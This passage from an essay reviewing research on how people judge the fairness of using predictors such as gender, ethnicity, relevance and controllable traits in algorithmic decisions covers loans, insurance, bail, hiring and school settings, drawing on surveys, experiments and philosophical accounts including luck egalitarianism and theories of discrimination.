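Grgić-Hlača and colleagues checked whether asking about fairness changes how people rate a predictor's properties. In a pilot survey that didn't ask about fairness, the ratings had almost the same distribution as in the main survey, which rules out a large effect of the question itself. However, people can have an opinion about whether a predictor is fair before anyone asks, and that opinion could affect how they rate its properties. The data are correlational, and the same people rated both fairness and the properties,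 so the regression can't show whether people think a predictor is unfair because they consider it irrelevant, or the other way round.

### Is "relevant" just another word for "fair"?

A larger set of surveys tested the wording. For a master's thesis, *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, Albach (2021) surveyed 2,157 crowdworkers about six decisions: bail, loans, insurance rates, unemployment aid, which hospital patients should get extra care, and which reports child protective services should investigate. In the main surveys, each respondent judged one of these decisions. Albach and Wright (2021) also published a conference paper with the same title.

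The eight properties predicted fairness judgments in all six settings. Excluding neutral answers, their overall accuracy was 82%, compared with 90.5% for the crowdworkers in 2018. Weights from one setting predicted judgments in the others with around 80% accuracy. People seem to reason similarly about loans and bail, even though they care about different facts in each.

But in most settings, relevance alone predicted fairness better than the other seven properties together, and it often did as well as all eight. Albach found the same when reanalyzing the 2018 data. People may care about relevance above all, or the question about relevance may have been the question about fairness reworded.

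Albach therefore ran two more surveys. In one, 585 people saw the statement that using the information "would increase the accuracy" of decisions, instead of the less specific one about relevance. Predictions of people's fairness judgments got worse in every setting except the hospital, which suggests that some people had used "relevant" as a synonym for "fair". But in most settings, the accuracy statement alone predicted fairness judgments better than any combination of the other properties.

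In the other survey, 592 people rated only the seven remaining properties. Albach wanted to know whether the question about relevance had drawn attention away from them, and found that it had, slightly. Whether a predictor causes the outcome now carried more weight in every setting, reliability in all but insurance, and control and disparity in a few. But the seven properties together predicted fairness about as well as before.

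Albach concludes that people mainly care whether a predictor makes decisions more accurate. Computer scientists often assume a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because removing a predictor that people dislike usually makes an algorithm less accurate. If Albach is right, the loss of accuracy could make the algorithm seem less fair.

This conclusion goes a bit too far. The surveys didn't tell respondents how accurate any predictor was, so they measured *beliefs* about accuracy, and someone who dislikes a predictor may also doubt that it works. Unlike a survey of beliefs, an experiment that states how much race or gender improves accuracy can separate dislike of a predictor from doubts about its accuracy. The conclusion also has to fit with Kiviat's finding that a statistical link alone satisfied few respondents, which it does if people judge accuracy by looking for a connection that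 makes sense to them.

The results changed when Albach left out some groups. In the hospital data without white respondents, fairness judgments were better predicted by whether an attribute causes the outcome than by whether it increases accuracy. In the insurance data without men, accuracy no longer predicted these judgments as well as relevance did. About two thirds of the respondents were white and 59% were men, so the overall results reflect the views of these groups more than the views of the people whom biased decisions are most likely to harm.

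### People cite more reasons than the formula needs

The reasons people give when asked differ from what the regressions suggest. In the 2018 pilot, where respondents chose from ready-made reasons, they chose relevance in 74% of their answers, and reliability and causing the outcome in more than 40% each. At least 15% of respondents used each of the other properties. Albach repeated this with 425 people, and at least 30% picked each property in every setting.

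Relevance predicts people's judgments almost by itself, even though most of the other properties matter to them too. Albach suggests that this is because people tend to pick the other properties alongside relevance. Suppose everyone who objects to a predictor because it's private also calls it irrelevant. Privacy would then be part of their reasoning, but adding it to a formula that already included relevance wouldn't improve the predictions. For the same reason, a small weight for control doesn't prove that people are indifferent to control.

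Similarly, people evidently care about disparities when someone points them out. Albach describes an earlier experiment in which Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether it was fair to use each of nine predictors to estimate the risk of reoffending. They then asked again, adding that the predictor made Black people more likely to be assessed as high risk. Support fell noticeably for all nine. People may not think of disparities when they rate a predictor on its own, or may not know which predictors cause them.

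### Gender and race in the six settings

Albach's surveys fill one gap in the 2018 study by asking about gender in four settings (hospital care, insurance, loans and unemployment aid) and about race in one (hospital care). Agreement about whether it is fair to use gender varied widely, from 0.11 for hospital care to 0.57 for loans. These scores measure how much people agreed, not whether they thought using gender was fair. Agreement probably differed because gender can matter medically but has no obvious connection to repaying a loan. Respondents also agreed more about whether gender is relevant to loans (0.48) than to hospital care (0.34).

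Respondents disagreed strongly about whether people can change their gender by choice. Agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.14 across the four settings, compared with 0.53 for race. Some respondents may have been thinking of gender transition. Whatever the reason, researchers can't assume that the public sees gender as outside a person's control in the way that race is.

Albach's formulas pool all the predictors in a setting, so they don't show why people objected to gender or race. Only five of the 56 predictors, about 9%, were gender or race. A formula could get every judgment about those five wrong and still be right about 91% of the time overall. The finding that relevance and accuracy matter most is therefore well supported for predictors in general, but much less so for gender and race.

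Starke and colleagues found in their 2021 review that people in other studies also generally thought it fairest to use predictors that relate directly to the decision, and most unfair to use unrelated ones. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* adds that people's individual characteristics, which may include their politics, explain part of the variation in these judgments. Shared reasoning about predictors' properties is therefore only part of the explanation.

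### Why people leave gender out of a loan decision

Recent interviews help clarify what people mean when they call gender irrelevant. In *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), 30 people without expertise in AI each spent nearly two hours examining a model that uses 20 facts about loan applicants, including age and gender, to rate them as good or bad credit risks. Participants chose which facts to check for unfair treatment in the model's decisions, and how to check. The task was therefore about outcomes, and nobody asked them which predictors the model should use.

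Seven participants brought up relevance anyway. Four said that the model should just work out whether a person could afford the loan. They favored facts such as the size of the loan and the applicant's existing credits, and disregarded gender because it seemed unrelated. Three others did the task as intended but also wanted the model to leave out facts they considered irrelevant, such as gender, having a telephone, being a foreign worker and how long the applicant had lived at an address.

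The 26 people who did the task as intended also gave reasons for how they chose and ranked age, gender and foreign-worker status. Sixteen said that these facts have nothing to do with repaying a loan. One participant said of age that the decision should be "based on whether or not they can pay back the loan". Twelve objected to discriminating against people for inherent traits or social labels. The two reasons are compatible, and at least two people must have given both.

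This supports the survey findings, because people mentioned relevance without choosing it from a list. But a sample of 26 people can't show how common each reason is among the public. Luo and colleagues recruited them through social media and university channels, and all but one had a university degree. The software also included an explanation of protected attributes, which may have encouraged people to think about discrimination.

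Participants applied the same standard to attributes that no law protects. Fifteen of the 26 wanted to check whether the model treated people with and without a telephone differently, and one called the use of that attribute "just nonsense". Eight didn't want the model to prejudge applicants' choices, such as what they planned to spend the loan on. Applicants control these choices, so lack of control can't explain the eight participants' objection.

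## Is lack of control the reason gender and ethnicity seem unjust?

Even if lack of control can't explain objections to facts that people choose, such as the purpose of a loan, it could still explain why people object to gender and ethnicity. The argument goes like this:

1. People should not be worse off because of something they did not choose.
2. Nobody chooses their gender or ethnicity.
3. So a prediction is unjust if it makes someone worse off because of their gender or ethnicity.

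Philosophers mostly argue about the first premise, referred to here as the luck principle. The claim that nobody chooses their gender or ethnicity is less controversial, although Albach's respondents disagreed strongly about gender.

The argument could be sound without being the reason people object. Jack's parents might believe the luck principle but object to the use of his gender mainly because they don't see what being a boy has to do with graduating. If people accept many predictors that are unjust under the principle, their judgments probably aren't based on it.

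### Brute luck and option luck

The luck principle is the core of luck egalitarianism, which grew out of two articles that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin published in 1981. Dworkin distinguished between option luck and brute luck. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) defines option luck as the result of a deliberate gamble that a person could have anticipated and declined, and brute luck as the result of a gamble that the person had no reasonable way to avoid. Someone who loses their savings at poker has bad option luck, and someone born with a heart defect has bad brute luck. Luck egalitarians want to correct inequalities that come from brute luck, but not those that come from option luck. In 1989 another philosopher, G. A. Cohen, argued that egalitarians should aim to remove disadvantages that don't reflect a person's own choices.

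*Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) points out that this view raises the question of which variables a fair model should include. Dropping only gender and ethnicity would still leave predictors that students don't fully control, such as absences, since students can miss school because they are ill or the bus doesn't come. According to *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020), one can see even people's abilities and behavior as responses to circumstances they were born into. A school that dropped every predictor affected by brute luck would have almost none left.

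The economist John Roemer proposed a way around this problem. As *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) describes it, Roemer doesn't try to divide each person's record into luck and choice. He controls for a few matters of brute luck that are known to affect people's opportunities, such as race, gender and disability, and compares people with others in the same circumstances. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (2018) writes the condition as

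F^φ(· | c, π) = F^φ(· | c′, π).

F is the distribution of outcomes people can expect under a policy φ, and c and c′ are two circumstances, such as being a man and being a woman. π is a person's rank for effort within their own group. People with the same rank should have the same prospects, whichever group they are in. If years of education measure effort, an employer following this rule would rank women among women and men among men. A man could then get a worse job than a woman with about as much education.

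Suppose 60% of the boys at Emma and Jack's school missed more than nine days last year, compared with 40% of the girls. Emma and Jack each missed nine, so Jack did better than 60% of the boys and Emma did better than 40% of the girls. On Roemer's view, Jack made more effort given his circumstances, and the school should give him credit for it, which requires knowing that he is a boy. The luck principle can therefore be a reason to *use* gender, and anyone who wants schools to ignore gender in every case needs another reason as well.

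### An experiment with lottery tickets

Micheli and Gagnon (2020), in *Unequal chances*, tested how closely perceived fairness is related to perceived control. They asked 82 undergraduates at Maastricht University in the Netherlands to imagine a lottery with a single prize of 10 euros, in which one person gets nine of the ten tickets and another person gets one. Neither person was the student. The students first rated the fairness of 11 ways of deciding who gets the nine tickets, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). They then rated how much control people have over their chances under each method, from 1 (no control) to 7 (full control).

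| Who gets nine of the ten tickets | Fairness | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The person who chose to help someone in need | 5.38 | 5.91 |
| The person who did more of a tedious computer task | 5.04 | 5.22 |
| The winner of a die roll | 4.63 | 1.55 |
| The person who did better in a general knowledge quiz | 4.38 | 4.98 |
| The person with the higher student ID number | 2.17 | 1.45 |
| The taller person | 1.37 | 1.27 |
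| The heavier person | 1.35 | 2.95 |
| The German | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| The person from the richer family | 1.29 | 1.50 |
| The man | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| The person with lighter skin | 1.13 | 1.26 |

Gender and skin color are at or near the bottom of both columns, as the luck principle predicts. Micheli and Gagnon also calculated the correlation between fairness and control for each student, except three whose answers didn't vary enough. The correlation was positive for 95% of the other 79, and at least 0.6 for 63% of them.

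The die roll doesn't fit this explanation, however. Neither person agreed to gamble, so the outcome is almost pure brute luck, yet the students thought it roughly as fair as rewarding effort or knowledge. Micheli and Gagnon suggest that people may accept luck when the outcome is still undecided, as with a die not yet rolled, but not when it was settled long ago, as with a person's height. They also suggest that people often agree to settle things with dice but hardly ever by comparing heights.

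Control mostly separates helpfulness, effort and knowledge from everything else. The correlation between fairness and control is 0.80 across all 11 averages in the table, but about zero across the other eight. Eight averages are very few, and this result depends heavily on two of them, the die roll and weight. Students thought people had some control over their weight but considered weight as unfair a basis as height.

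People also admire helpfulness, effort and knowledge, which might be why the students wanted to reward them. Micheli and Gagnon reversed the rules, so that the nine tickets went to the person who did *less* of the computer task. The fairness rating fell from 5.04 to 2.52, even though people can choose how hard to work under either rule. When the tickets went to the person who had refused to help someone in need, the rating fell from 5.38 to 1.93. So the students didn't accept an inequality just because the loser could have avoided it, but they still thought it fairer to reward someone for doing less work than for being a man.

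The students rated favoring the person with darker skin as slightly fairer than favoring the person with lighter skin (1.44 versus 1.13), and favoring the person from the poorer family as clearly fairer than favoring the person from the richer one (2.74 versus 1.29). Nobody chooses their skin color or their parents' income, so lack of control can't account for these differences. For gender, the students' ratings for favoring a woman (1.32) and favoring a man (1.21) did not differ significantly. But Feess, Feld and Noy found that Americans judge labor market discrimination against women as morally worse than discrimination against men in otherwise identical scenarios, even though men and women have equally little control over their gender.

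The experiment has some weaknesses as evidence about algorithms. A lottery doesn't predict anything, so the students had no reason to think gender was relevant, and they might have minded its use less if it had been relevant. Almost half of the fairness ratings were the lowest possible, which makes it hard to see differences between the most disliked factors. Because the students always rated fairness first, some may have chosen their control ratings to match, although Micheli and Gagnon doubt the order made much difference.

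### Changing control but not the risk

A better test would keep a predictor's accuracy the same and vary only how much control people have over it. Half the participants could read that an inherited condition lowers a student's chance of graduating by 12 percentage points, and the other half could read the same about a habit. If control matters in itself, the first group should find it less fair to use the predictor. Researchers don't seem to have run this experiment on algorithms in schools or hiring.

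The closest study is a student thesis by Tromm about health insurance. Dutch respondents read about a smoker with lung cancer and an obese person with type 2 diabetes. One randomly chosen group also read about behavioral causes of these people's choices, another read about genetic causes, and a third got no explanation. Both explanations reduced support for charging the smoker more, as one would expect if people care about control. Neither had an effect for the obese person.

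In their survey of insurance pricing, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues asked respondents whether a policyholder could influence the premium under each practice. Respondents who saw more influence also found the practices fairer (R² = 0.54), but fairness was more strongly linked to logic. Both links appear to be based on differences between respondents. Across the average ratings of 12 practices, which show differences between the practices themselves, fairness has a correlation of 0.88 with influence and 0.98 with logic. Influence and logic also tend to go together, so 12 practices are too few to separate their effects properly.

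Respondents gave age and the color of the car similar scores for influence, 2.4 and 2.2 on the five-point scale, but they gave age 2.8 for fairness and color only 1.6. Perceived logic could explain that gap, since respondents found using age more logical than using color. Gender got 1.8 for influence and 1.7 for fairness, so respondents considered it about as unfair as color, which buyers usually choose.

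Genetic tests are a useful case because they can reveal a real risk that nobody chose. In *Community concerns about genetic discrimination in life insurance persist in Australia*, 82% of 350 people who had been offered such a test said that life insurers shouldn't be allowed to use the results to refuse cover or charge more, and 4% said they should. The luck principle predicts this result, but these people also had a personal interest in the answer.

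Interviews in *Uninsurable because of a genetic test* suggest a further reason. Many participants complained that insurers looked at people's genes and ignored what they had done to reduce their risk. A man with inherited high cholesterol, for example, thought that his medication and lifestyle might put him at lower risk than someone who took poor care of their health. This complaint is partly about control, because the insurer ignores the part of the risk that he can change, and partly about accuracy. A participant in the minority who would let insurers use the tests said of people with genetic diseases that "it's not their fault, but we live in a commercial world." That person evidently didn't think that being blameless was enough reason to stop insurers from using the tests.

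### Talent

Talent, like ethnicity, is brute luck, and *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* lists both as natural lotteries, along with family background. Still, it doesn't seem unjust for an orchestra to turn down a violinist because she has a poor ear for pitch, but few people would say the same if it turned her down because of her ethnicity.

Defenders of the luck principle can reply that ability isn't all luck, because people have to practice to develop it. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* considers a similar objection. The reply also fits the Maastricht experiment, where students rated people's control over their knowledge at 4.98 out of 7. If people accept ability tests because they believe that anyone can improve, talent isn't a counterexample to the idea that perceived control drives their judgments. But the reply is limited, because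 the violinist may have practiced as much as the person who got the job, and the orchestra would still be entitled to choose the better player.

Another reply is that the principle applies to how people's lives go overall, not to each decision. The orchestra may hire the best violinist as long as society compensates the others, for instance through taxes and benefits. This protects the principle but weakens the argument about gender and ethnicity, because an employer could then reject applicants for their ethnicity as long as the state compensated them, and hardly anyone would call that just.

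### Religion, groceries and caring for a parent

People can change their religion, but the law often protects it anyway. In *Against Immutability* (2015), the legal scholar Jessica Clarke writes that US courts often say the law protects *immutable* characteristics, such as sex and race. More recently, she writes, gay rights advocates persuaded courts to include traits too important for anyone to be asked to change, such as religion and sexual orientation. Clarke calls the older idea protection from chance and the newer one protection for choice.

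The newer idea is a reasonable reply to the example of religion. It protects traits according to how much a person would sacrifice by changing them, and giving up one's faith to get a better score would be a great sacrifice. But Clarke objects that this test can conceal moral judgments about which traits deserve respect, and that it leaves out traits that are stigmatized but not essential to anyone's identity. She discusses weight, pregnancy and criminal records as difficult cases. The newer idea also changes the original argument, because being unable to choose a trait and being entitled to keep it are different reasons for protecting it.

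The law doesn't protect every unchosen trait either. *Grounding unlawful discrimination* (Foran, 2022) contrasts sex, race and religion with height and hair color, which are not protected, and concludes that immutability isn't a necessary condition for protection. But the Maastricht students rated height almost as unfair as gender, so for height the luck principle fits their judgments better than it fits the law.

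Kiviat's respondents rated grocery purchases about as unfair as race, but this is only weak evidence against the luck principle. The principle doesn't imply that every chosen predictor is fair, so people can hold it and still object to the use of groceries or religion on other grounds. Those objections show that the principle doesn't explain every judgment of unfairness. Only unchosen predictors that people accept, such as talent, count directly against it.

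Some choices also seem wrong to penalize. *Fairness in Machine Learning* reports an objection by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson that luck egalitarianism fails people who give up full-time paid work to look after dependents, because they chose to. A hiring algorithm that marks down gaps in employment would likewise penalize an applicant who spent two years caring for a parent. Some luck egalitarians answer that society should still compensate people for the costs of choices that are morally required or benefit others. That seems right, but it means the fairness of a disadvantage depends on why someone made a choice as well as whether they made one.

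### Disability and offers of help

Students surveyed by Gajavalli and colleagues agreed that using impairment to predict dropout is inappropriate because they have no control over it. But a university needs to know which students are dyslexic to offer them extra time in exams. The luck principle doesn't forbid this use of disability, because it only condemns making people worse off. Luck egalitarians would often insist on the extra time, since it makes up for a disadvantage the students didn't choose.

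When help is scarce, the luck principle can also count against using gender to help people, depending on what happens to those who don't get the help. If a school has one tutoring place and gives it to Jack because he is a boy, Emma goes without because she is a girl. Cancer screening raises a similar problem. In the survey reported in *Acceptability and potential impact on uptake of using different risk stratification approaches*, a significant proportion of participants were uncomfortable with offering screening only to men.

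### How much lack of control explains

Lack of control probably explains part of the objection to gender and ethnicity as predictors. This is consistent with the gap between gender and effort in the Maastricht experiment, the resistance to genetic tests, and the effect of Tromm's explanations on attitudes to the smoker. Control had little weight in the bail survey, but that doesn't rule out this explanation because the survey left out gender and race.

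Lack of control explains little about why people treat one unchosen predictor differently from another. Dutch respondents found age a far fairer basis for car insurance than gender, although they thought people had little influence over the premium in either case. In the studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed, people objected more to political affiliation than to age, which does not fit the luck principle well, since people have more control over their politics. Relevance explains some of these differences, because people can see why age might affect driving. But Kiviat's respondents rated race below sex for car insurance even after reading that both helped the company predict claims, and nobody chooses either one. Something besides lack of control must therefore help explain why ethnicity seems especially unfair.

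## Do stereotyping and past discrimination explain the judgment better?

Besides lack of control, three explanations might account for why people object to using gender and ethnicity as predictors, often more strongly to ethnicity. One is that using these attributes stereotypes people, which here means judging them by what other members of their group have done. Another is that some distinctions demean people because of how others treated their group in the past. The third is that certain statistics may be taboo, so that many people refuse to use them even if they are accurate.

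These explanations lead to different predictions. If people object to stereotyping, they should object equally whether men or women lose out, or Black people or White people. If they object because of past discrimination, their judgments should depend heavily on which group loses out. And if they are obeying a taboo, telling them that a statistic is accurate shouldn't change their minds.

### Treating people as individuals

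Hinsch's *Differences That Make a Difference* describes employers who hesitate to promote women because women of a certain age leave promising careers for family reasons more often than men do. This seems unfair to an ambitious young woman who never considered leaving. The obvious complaint is that the employer hasn't treated her as an individual.

Taken literally, however, that complaint applies to every statistical prediction, including predictions from accident history, which Kiviat's respondents rated the fairest predictor for car insurance. Anyone who objects to using gender because it stereotypes people therefore has to explain why using accident history is different.

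In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that the requirement to treat people as individuals allows generalizing about them but demands respect for their autonomy, their capacity to shape their own lives. On a natural reading, using a driver's accident history meets this requirement because it records something the driver did, while using gender does not.

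That makes the explanation hard to tell apart from lack of control, since both favor facts that reflect people's choices. The two explanations have different implications when an algorithm already uses a person's own record. Emma and Jack's school uses absences, suspensions and test scores as well as gender. Under the luck principle, the result is still unfair if the lower score leaves Jack worse off. It is less clear that the school has failed to treat Jack as an individual, because it considered what he has done. An experiment could compare an algorithm that uses gender alone with one that uses gender alongside a detailed record, but none of the studies discussed here does so.

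Eidelson later developed a broader account of wrongful discrimination, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry summarizes. On this account, discrimination is wrong because of how the person discriminating deliberates. A manager who fires a woman out of dislike for women gives her interests too little weight, which is disrespectful even if she never learns the reason and soon finds a better-paid job. The account explains what is wrong with the manager's decision better than it explains what is wrong with using gender as a predictor. A school could give Emma's and Jack's interests equal weight and still use gender to find the students who most need a tutor.

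### Distinctions that demean

Another philosopher, Deborah Hellman, looks at what a distinction expresses, whatever the decision-maker was thinking. On this view, firing a woman because of her sex demeans her because sexists have long used sex to deny women equal standing at work. It would be arbitrary to fire her for the number of syllables in her last name, but that wouldn't carry the same message. Hellman adds that people can only demean those they have power over. Schools and employers usually have that power.

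On this view, using race to predict dropout could demean Black students even if the scores were accurate and the staff wanted to help. Jack would have a weaker claim that using gender demeans him, because boys have no comparable history of exclusion from school, so his parents would probably need a different objection.

Critics doubt that a demeaning message is wrong in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a tourist who says a slur without knowing what it means. If the word hurts nobody and the tourist can't be blamed for not knowing, it isn't obvious that the tourist has done anything wrong. Perhaps the message matters only because of the harm it does, or because the speaker should have thought about that harm.

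In *Does harm or disrespect make discrimination wrong?*, Hallsson (2025) found that ordinary people think both harm and disrespect make discrimination wrong. Hallsson and Hvid, in *Moral Judgments of Discrimination*, then used workplace vignettes to compare disrespect in what an act expresses with disrespect in how someone deliberates. What the act expressed affected everyone's judgments, while differences in deliberation affected only those of Republicans and Independents. This favors Hellman's kind of explanation over Eidelson's, at least for Democrats. But people may not think one line in a list of predictors expresses anything, so the result might not apply to algorithms.

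### Insurance prices and forbidden base rates

A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in a group, such as the share of boys who graduate on time. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) call a base rate forbidden if a good statistician would use it without hesitation but using it deeply offends a religious or political community. They argue that communities treat some values as sacred, and that racial equality is one of these for many Americans. People who see someone violate a sacred value respond with outrage, without weighing the pros and cons.

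In one experiment, 199 undergraduates read about an executive deciding whether to sell home insurance in six towns. Each year, fires or break-ins damaged 10% of the houses in three of the towns and fewer than 1% in the others. Some students read nothing about race, while others read that the high-risk towns were 85% Black. In a version that the researchers added later, those towns were 85% White. The researchers classed the students as racial liberals, moderates or conservatives based on questions about race relations they had answered beforehand.

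When the high-risk towns were mostly Black, liberals rated their support for charging the same price everywhere at 6.6 out of 9 on average, compared with 4.9 for moderates. Liberals supported equal prices significantly less when the high-risk towns were mostly White, though that comparison seems to include only about 40 students. Conservatives' answers didn't differ significantly between the two cases.

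Liberals were more likely than other participants to say that the company should not use the statistics even if they were true, and that charging different prices would be wrong even if it was more profitable. They were no more likely to dispute the statistics. So their objection doesn't seem to come from doubts about accuracy, an explanation that Albach's surveys didn't rule out.

For another experiment, 330 people played insurance agents and set a price for a homeowner in the riskiest of three zones in Columbus, Ohio. The company's figures implied a premium of $1,000 for that zone, or $430 if everyone in the city paid the same. Some participants then learned that the riskiest zone was 70% Black and the safest only 10%. Given a chance to change the price, 27 of 52 liberals lowered it, but only 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives did. Liberals cut their price by $190 on average, and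 everyone else by $22. (Eleven people raised it, nine of them conservatives.)

The liberals also seemed to want to make amends, which Tetlock and colleagues call moral cleansing. Their combined score for interest in a rally for racial equality and in events such as an African American art show was 13.8 out of 18, compared with 10.6 for liberals who hadn't heard about the zones' racial makeup.

However, the agents used a neighborhood's fire risk as a predictor, and neither company used race. Participants objected when they found out who would pay more. The experiments are therefore better evidence about reactions to unequal outcomes than about reactions to predictors. People who object to charging mostly Black towns more would presumably also object to charging people more for being Black, but the experiments didn't test this.

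Liberals reacted differently to a White town than to a Black one. Lack of control can't explain this, because residents have no more control over their race in one town than in the other. A taboo on all racial statistics can't explain it either. Past discrimination can explain it, and Tetlock and colleagues conclude that liberals mainly wanted to protect a group that had already suffered discrimination.

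### Condemning an inference and making it anyway

People may also make judgments they would condemn in someone else. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, told 199 crowdworkers that a man had performed surgery and a woman had performed surgery. When asked who was more likely to be a doctor, 93% said the two were equally likely. They then read that a "person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. On average, they rated this statement 2.28 out of 7 for being fair, just, accurate and intelligent.

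Person X has a point, because more doctors are men and nurses can perform minor surgery such as removing skin cancers. Bayes' theorem shows how to combine the two facts:

P(doctor | surgery) / P(nurse | surgery) = [P(surgery | doctor) / P(surgery | nurse)] × [P(doctor) / P(nurse)]

Suppose a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and you think there is a 70% chance that the man is the doctor. Suppose also that doctors are nine times as likely as nurses to perform surgery. If you learn that the man performed surgery, the odds that he is the doctor are 9 × 70/30, or 21 to 1, a probability of 95%. If you learn instead that the woman performed surgery, the odds that she is the doctor are 9 × 30/70, or about 3.9 to 1, a probability of 79%. These two probabilities would be equal only if nurses never performed surgery, in which case both would be 100%.

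When the researchers asked another group for their own estimates, people reasoned much like this. Those who learned that the man had operated gave an average estimate of 86% that he was the doctor, while those who learned that the woman had operated gave an average estimate of 78% that she was.

In another study, 348 people each did both tasks. They first estimated the chance that someone who had talked to air traffic control during a flight was the pilot. Their estimates averaged 90% for a man and 68% for a woman. Later, 79% of them said that a man and a woman who had performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors, and the group's average rating of person X's statement was below the midpoint. Even those who rated the statement lowest had tended to give the man a higher chance of being the pilot.

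Cao and colleagues suggest a more charitable explanation than hypocrisy. Participants may have been judging person X's character, because they thought a sexist was more likely than a statistician to say what person X said. People might be equally suspicious of an employer who chooses to include gender in a hiring algorithm. Their low ratings of gender as a predictor therefore don't imply that they consider it uninformative or that they never use it themselves.

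The reaction also depended on the job. In another study, 604 people judged the same kind of statement about a man and a woman who had both carved up a pig, put out a fire or poured concrete. At least a third agreed that the man was more likely to be a butcher, firefighter or construction worker, and average ratings of person X's statement were close to neutral, at about 3.5 or higher. People don't choose their gender, and person X generalizes about women in all these cases, so neither lack of control nor a general objection to stereotyping explains why people judged the statement about doctors so much more harshly.

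Cao and colleagues point out that the proportion of men is about the same among butchers as among doctors, so base rates can't fully explain the difference either. They suggest that equality norms may be stronger for high-status jobs. This fits Hellman's account if doubting that a woman is a doctor belittles her in a way that doubting she is a butcher does not. But women have also had to fight to enter firefighting and construction, so a history of exclusion isn't enough to predict the difference.

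A simpler possibility is that part of the extra condemnation was for getting the facts wrong. Many people who aren't firefighters have put out a fire, but surgery sounds like something only doctors do. When asked, up to about 40% of participants said they believed that only doctors perform surgery, and for them person X's statement about doctors was false. In another version of the study, which made clear that one of the two people was a nurse, 91% still chose "equally likely". But that version didn't tell participants that nurses ever operate, so it doesn't rule out this explanation.

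### Does accuracy make it acceptable?

*When Do People View Discrimination as Morally Acceptable?* (Nørregaard) reports two experiments on recruitment with Danes and Americans. Participants were more willing to accept discrimination when they learned that it reflected accurate statistical differences between groups, and they judged employers harshly for relying on inaccurate ones. If using ethnicity were strictly taboo, evidence of accuracy would not make it more acceptable. Participants cared little about the employer's intentions, which is some evidence against the explanation that people object to discrimination because it involves disrespectful deliberation.

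In *Discrimination Preferences*, Gagnon and Nosenzo (2026) had people make choices that could affect real workers' pay. In the two main experiments, 2,893 UK adults chose which six workers from a pool should get a £2 bonus for a copying task. Each pool was half one group and half another, such as men and women. Participants saw how much work each group had done, but not each individual. They could pick any mix of the two groups or ask for a random draw. Gagnon and Nosenzo counted a random draw, or three workers from each group, as equal treatment.

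| Groups in the pool | Equal treatment when both groups did equally well | Equal treatment when one group did 50% more on average | Favored the group that did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 94% | 37% | 58% |
| Black and White workers | 95% | 49% | 45% |
| LGBTQ+ and other workers | 89% | 50% | 39% |

(These choices had no effect on participants' own pay. The last two columns don't add up to 100%, mostly because some people favored one group regardless of how much it had done.)

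Almost everyone ignored gender when it carried no information about the work, but a majority used it when it did. The workers' control over their gender was the same in both situations, so it cannot explain the change. The most obvious explanation is relevance. Participants were also more reluctant to use ethnicity than gender, though nobody chooses either. The figures for gender come from an experiment a year earlier with different people, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

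A substantial minority behaved as if using these attributes was off limits. When participants could earn more by favoring the group that had done more work, 32% on average still treated the groups equally.

The historical explanation fits the results of this experiment less well than those of the insurance studies. It predicts that people would be more reluctant to favor White workers for their higher average than to favor Black workers for theirs, because only favoring White workers repeats an old pattern of discrimination. Gagnon and Nosenzo found no significant difference overall. A large minority of individuals did respond differently depending on which group had the higher average, but this didn't result in greater overall protection for the disadvantaged groups. One reason may be that missing a £2 bonus seems trivial compared with being unable to afford home insurance. The bonuses also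 rewarded work that people had already done, so participants may feel differently about predicting how someone will perform in a job.

### Attributes with no history of discrimination

Past discrimination can't be the only reason people reject a predictor. The students in Micheli and Gagnon's study thought it nearly as unfair to favor the taller person as to favor the man, and Kiviat's respondents objected to the use of grocery purchases as much as to the use of race. Neither height nor grocery purchases have been a basis for discrimination like that against Black Americans. This is compatible with Hellman's account, which explains what makes discrimination wrong and allows for other objections to a predictor, such as that it is irrelevant or intrusive.

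The historical explanation is more useful for comparing predictors that people have been told are informative. It could explain why Kiviat's respondents rated race below sex for car insurance. Higher premiums for Black drivers would add to a long history of worse treatment, but higher premiums for men would not. In lending, where companies used to deny credit to women, the gap between race and sex was much smaller. This interpretation is speculative, since respondents didn't explain these ratings.

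A direct test would compare two attributes that nobody chooses and that predict equally well, but with a history of discrimination attached to only one, such as being born in August and belonging to an ethnic minority. People should find the two predictors equally unfair if only lack of control matters, and ethnicity more unfair if past discrimination matters. None of the studies described here makes that comparison for dropout prediction or hiring.

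## Do people want gender and ethnicity excluded in every case?

When no downside is mentioned, most people prefer an algorithm that ignores gender and ethnicity. If they treat this as an absolute rule, they should still prefer it after learning that ignoring these attributes can hurt women or Black people, whereas if they care about the results, many should change their minds. Most of the experiments that test this are about bail, though people also prefer algorithms that ignore these attributes in hiring.

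### The appeal of a blind hiring algorithm

Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024), in *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, asked 575 full-time workers in the US to imagine finding a promising job advertisement. It came with a notice that algorithms helped to screen applicants. Everyone read that the company had designed these algorithms to be fair with respect to race, gender and other protected attributes. One randomly chosen group read nothing more, while the others also read one of three explanations of what the algorithms did. These are the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 5:

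| Explanation in the notice | Procedural fairness | Distributive fairness | Interest in applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.35 | 3.37 | 2.86 |
| The algorithms are blind to these attributes | 3.57 | 3.57 | 2.97 |
| They give, for example, Black and White applicants similar chances of an interview | 3.31 | 3.31 | 2.76 |
| They do so only among qualified applicants | 3.39 | 3.39 | 2.81 |

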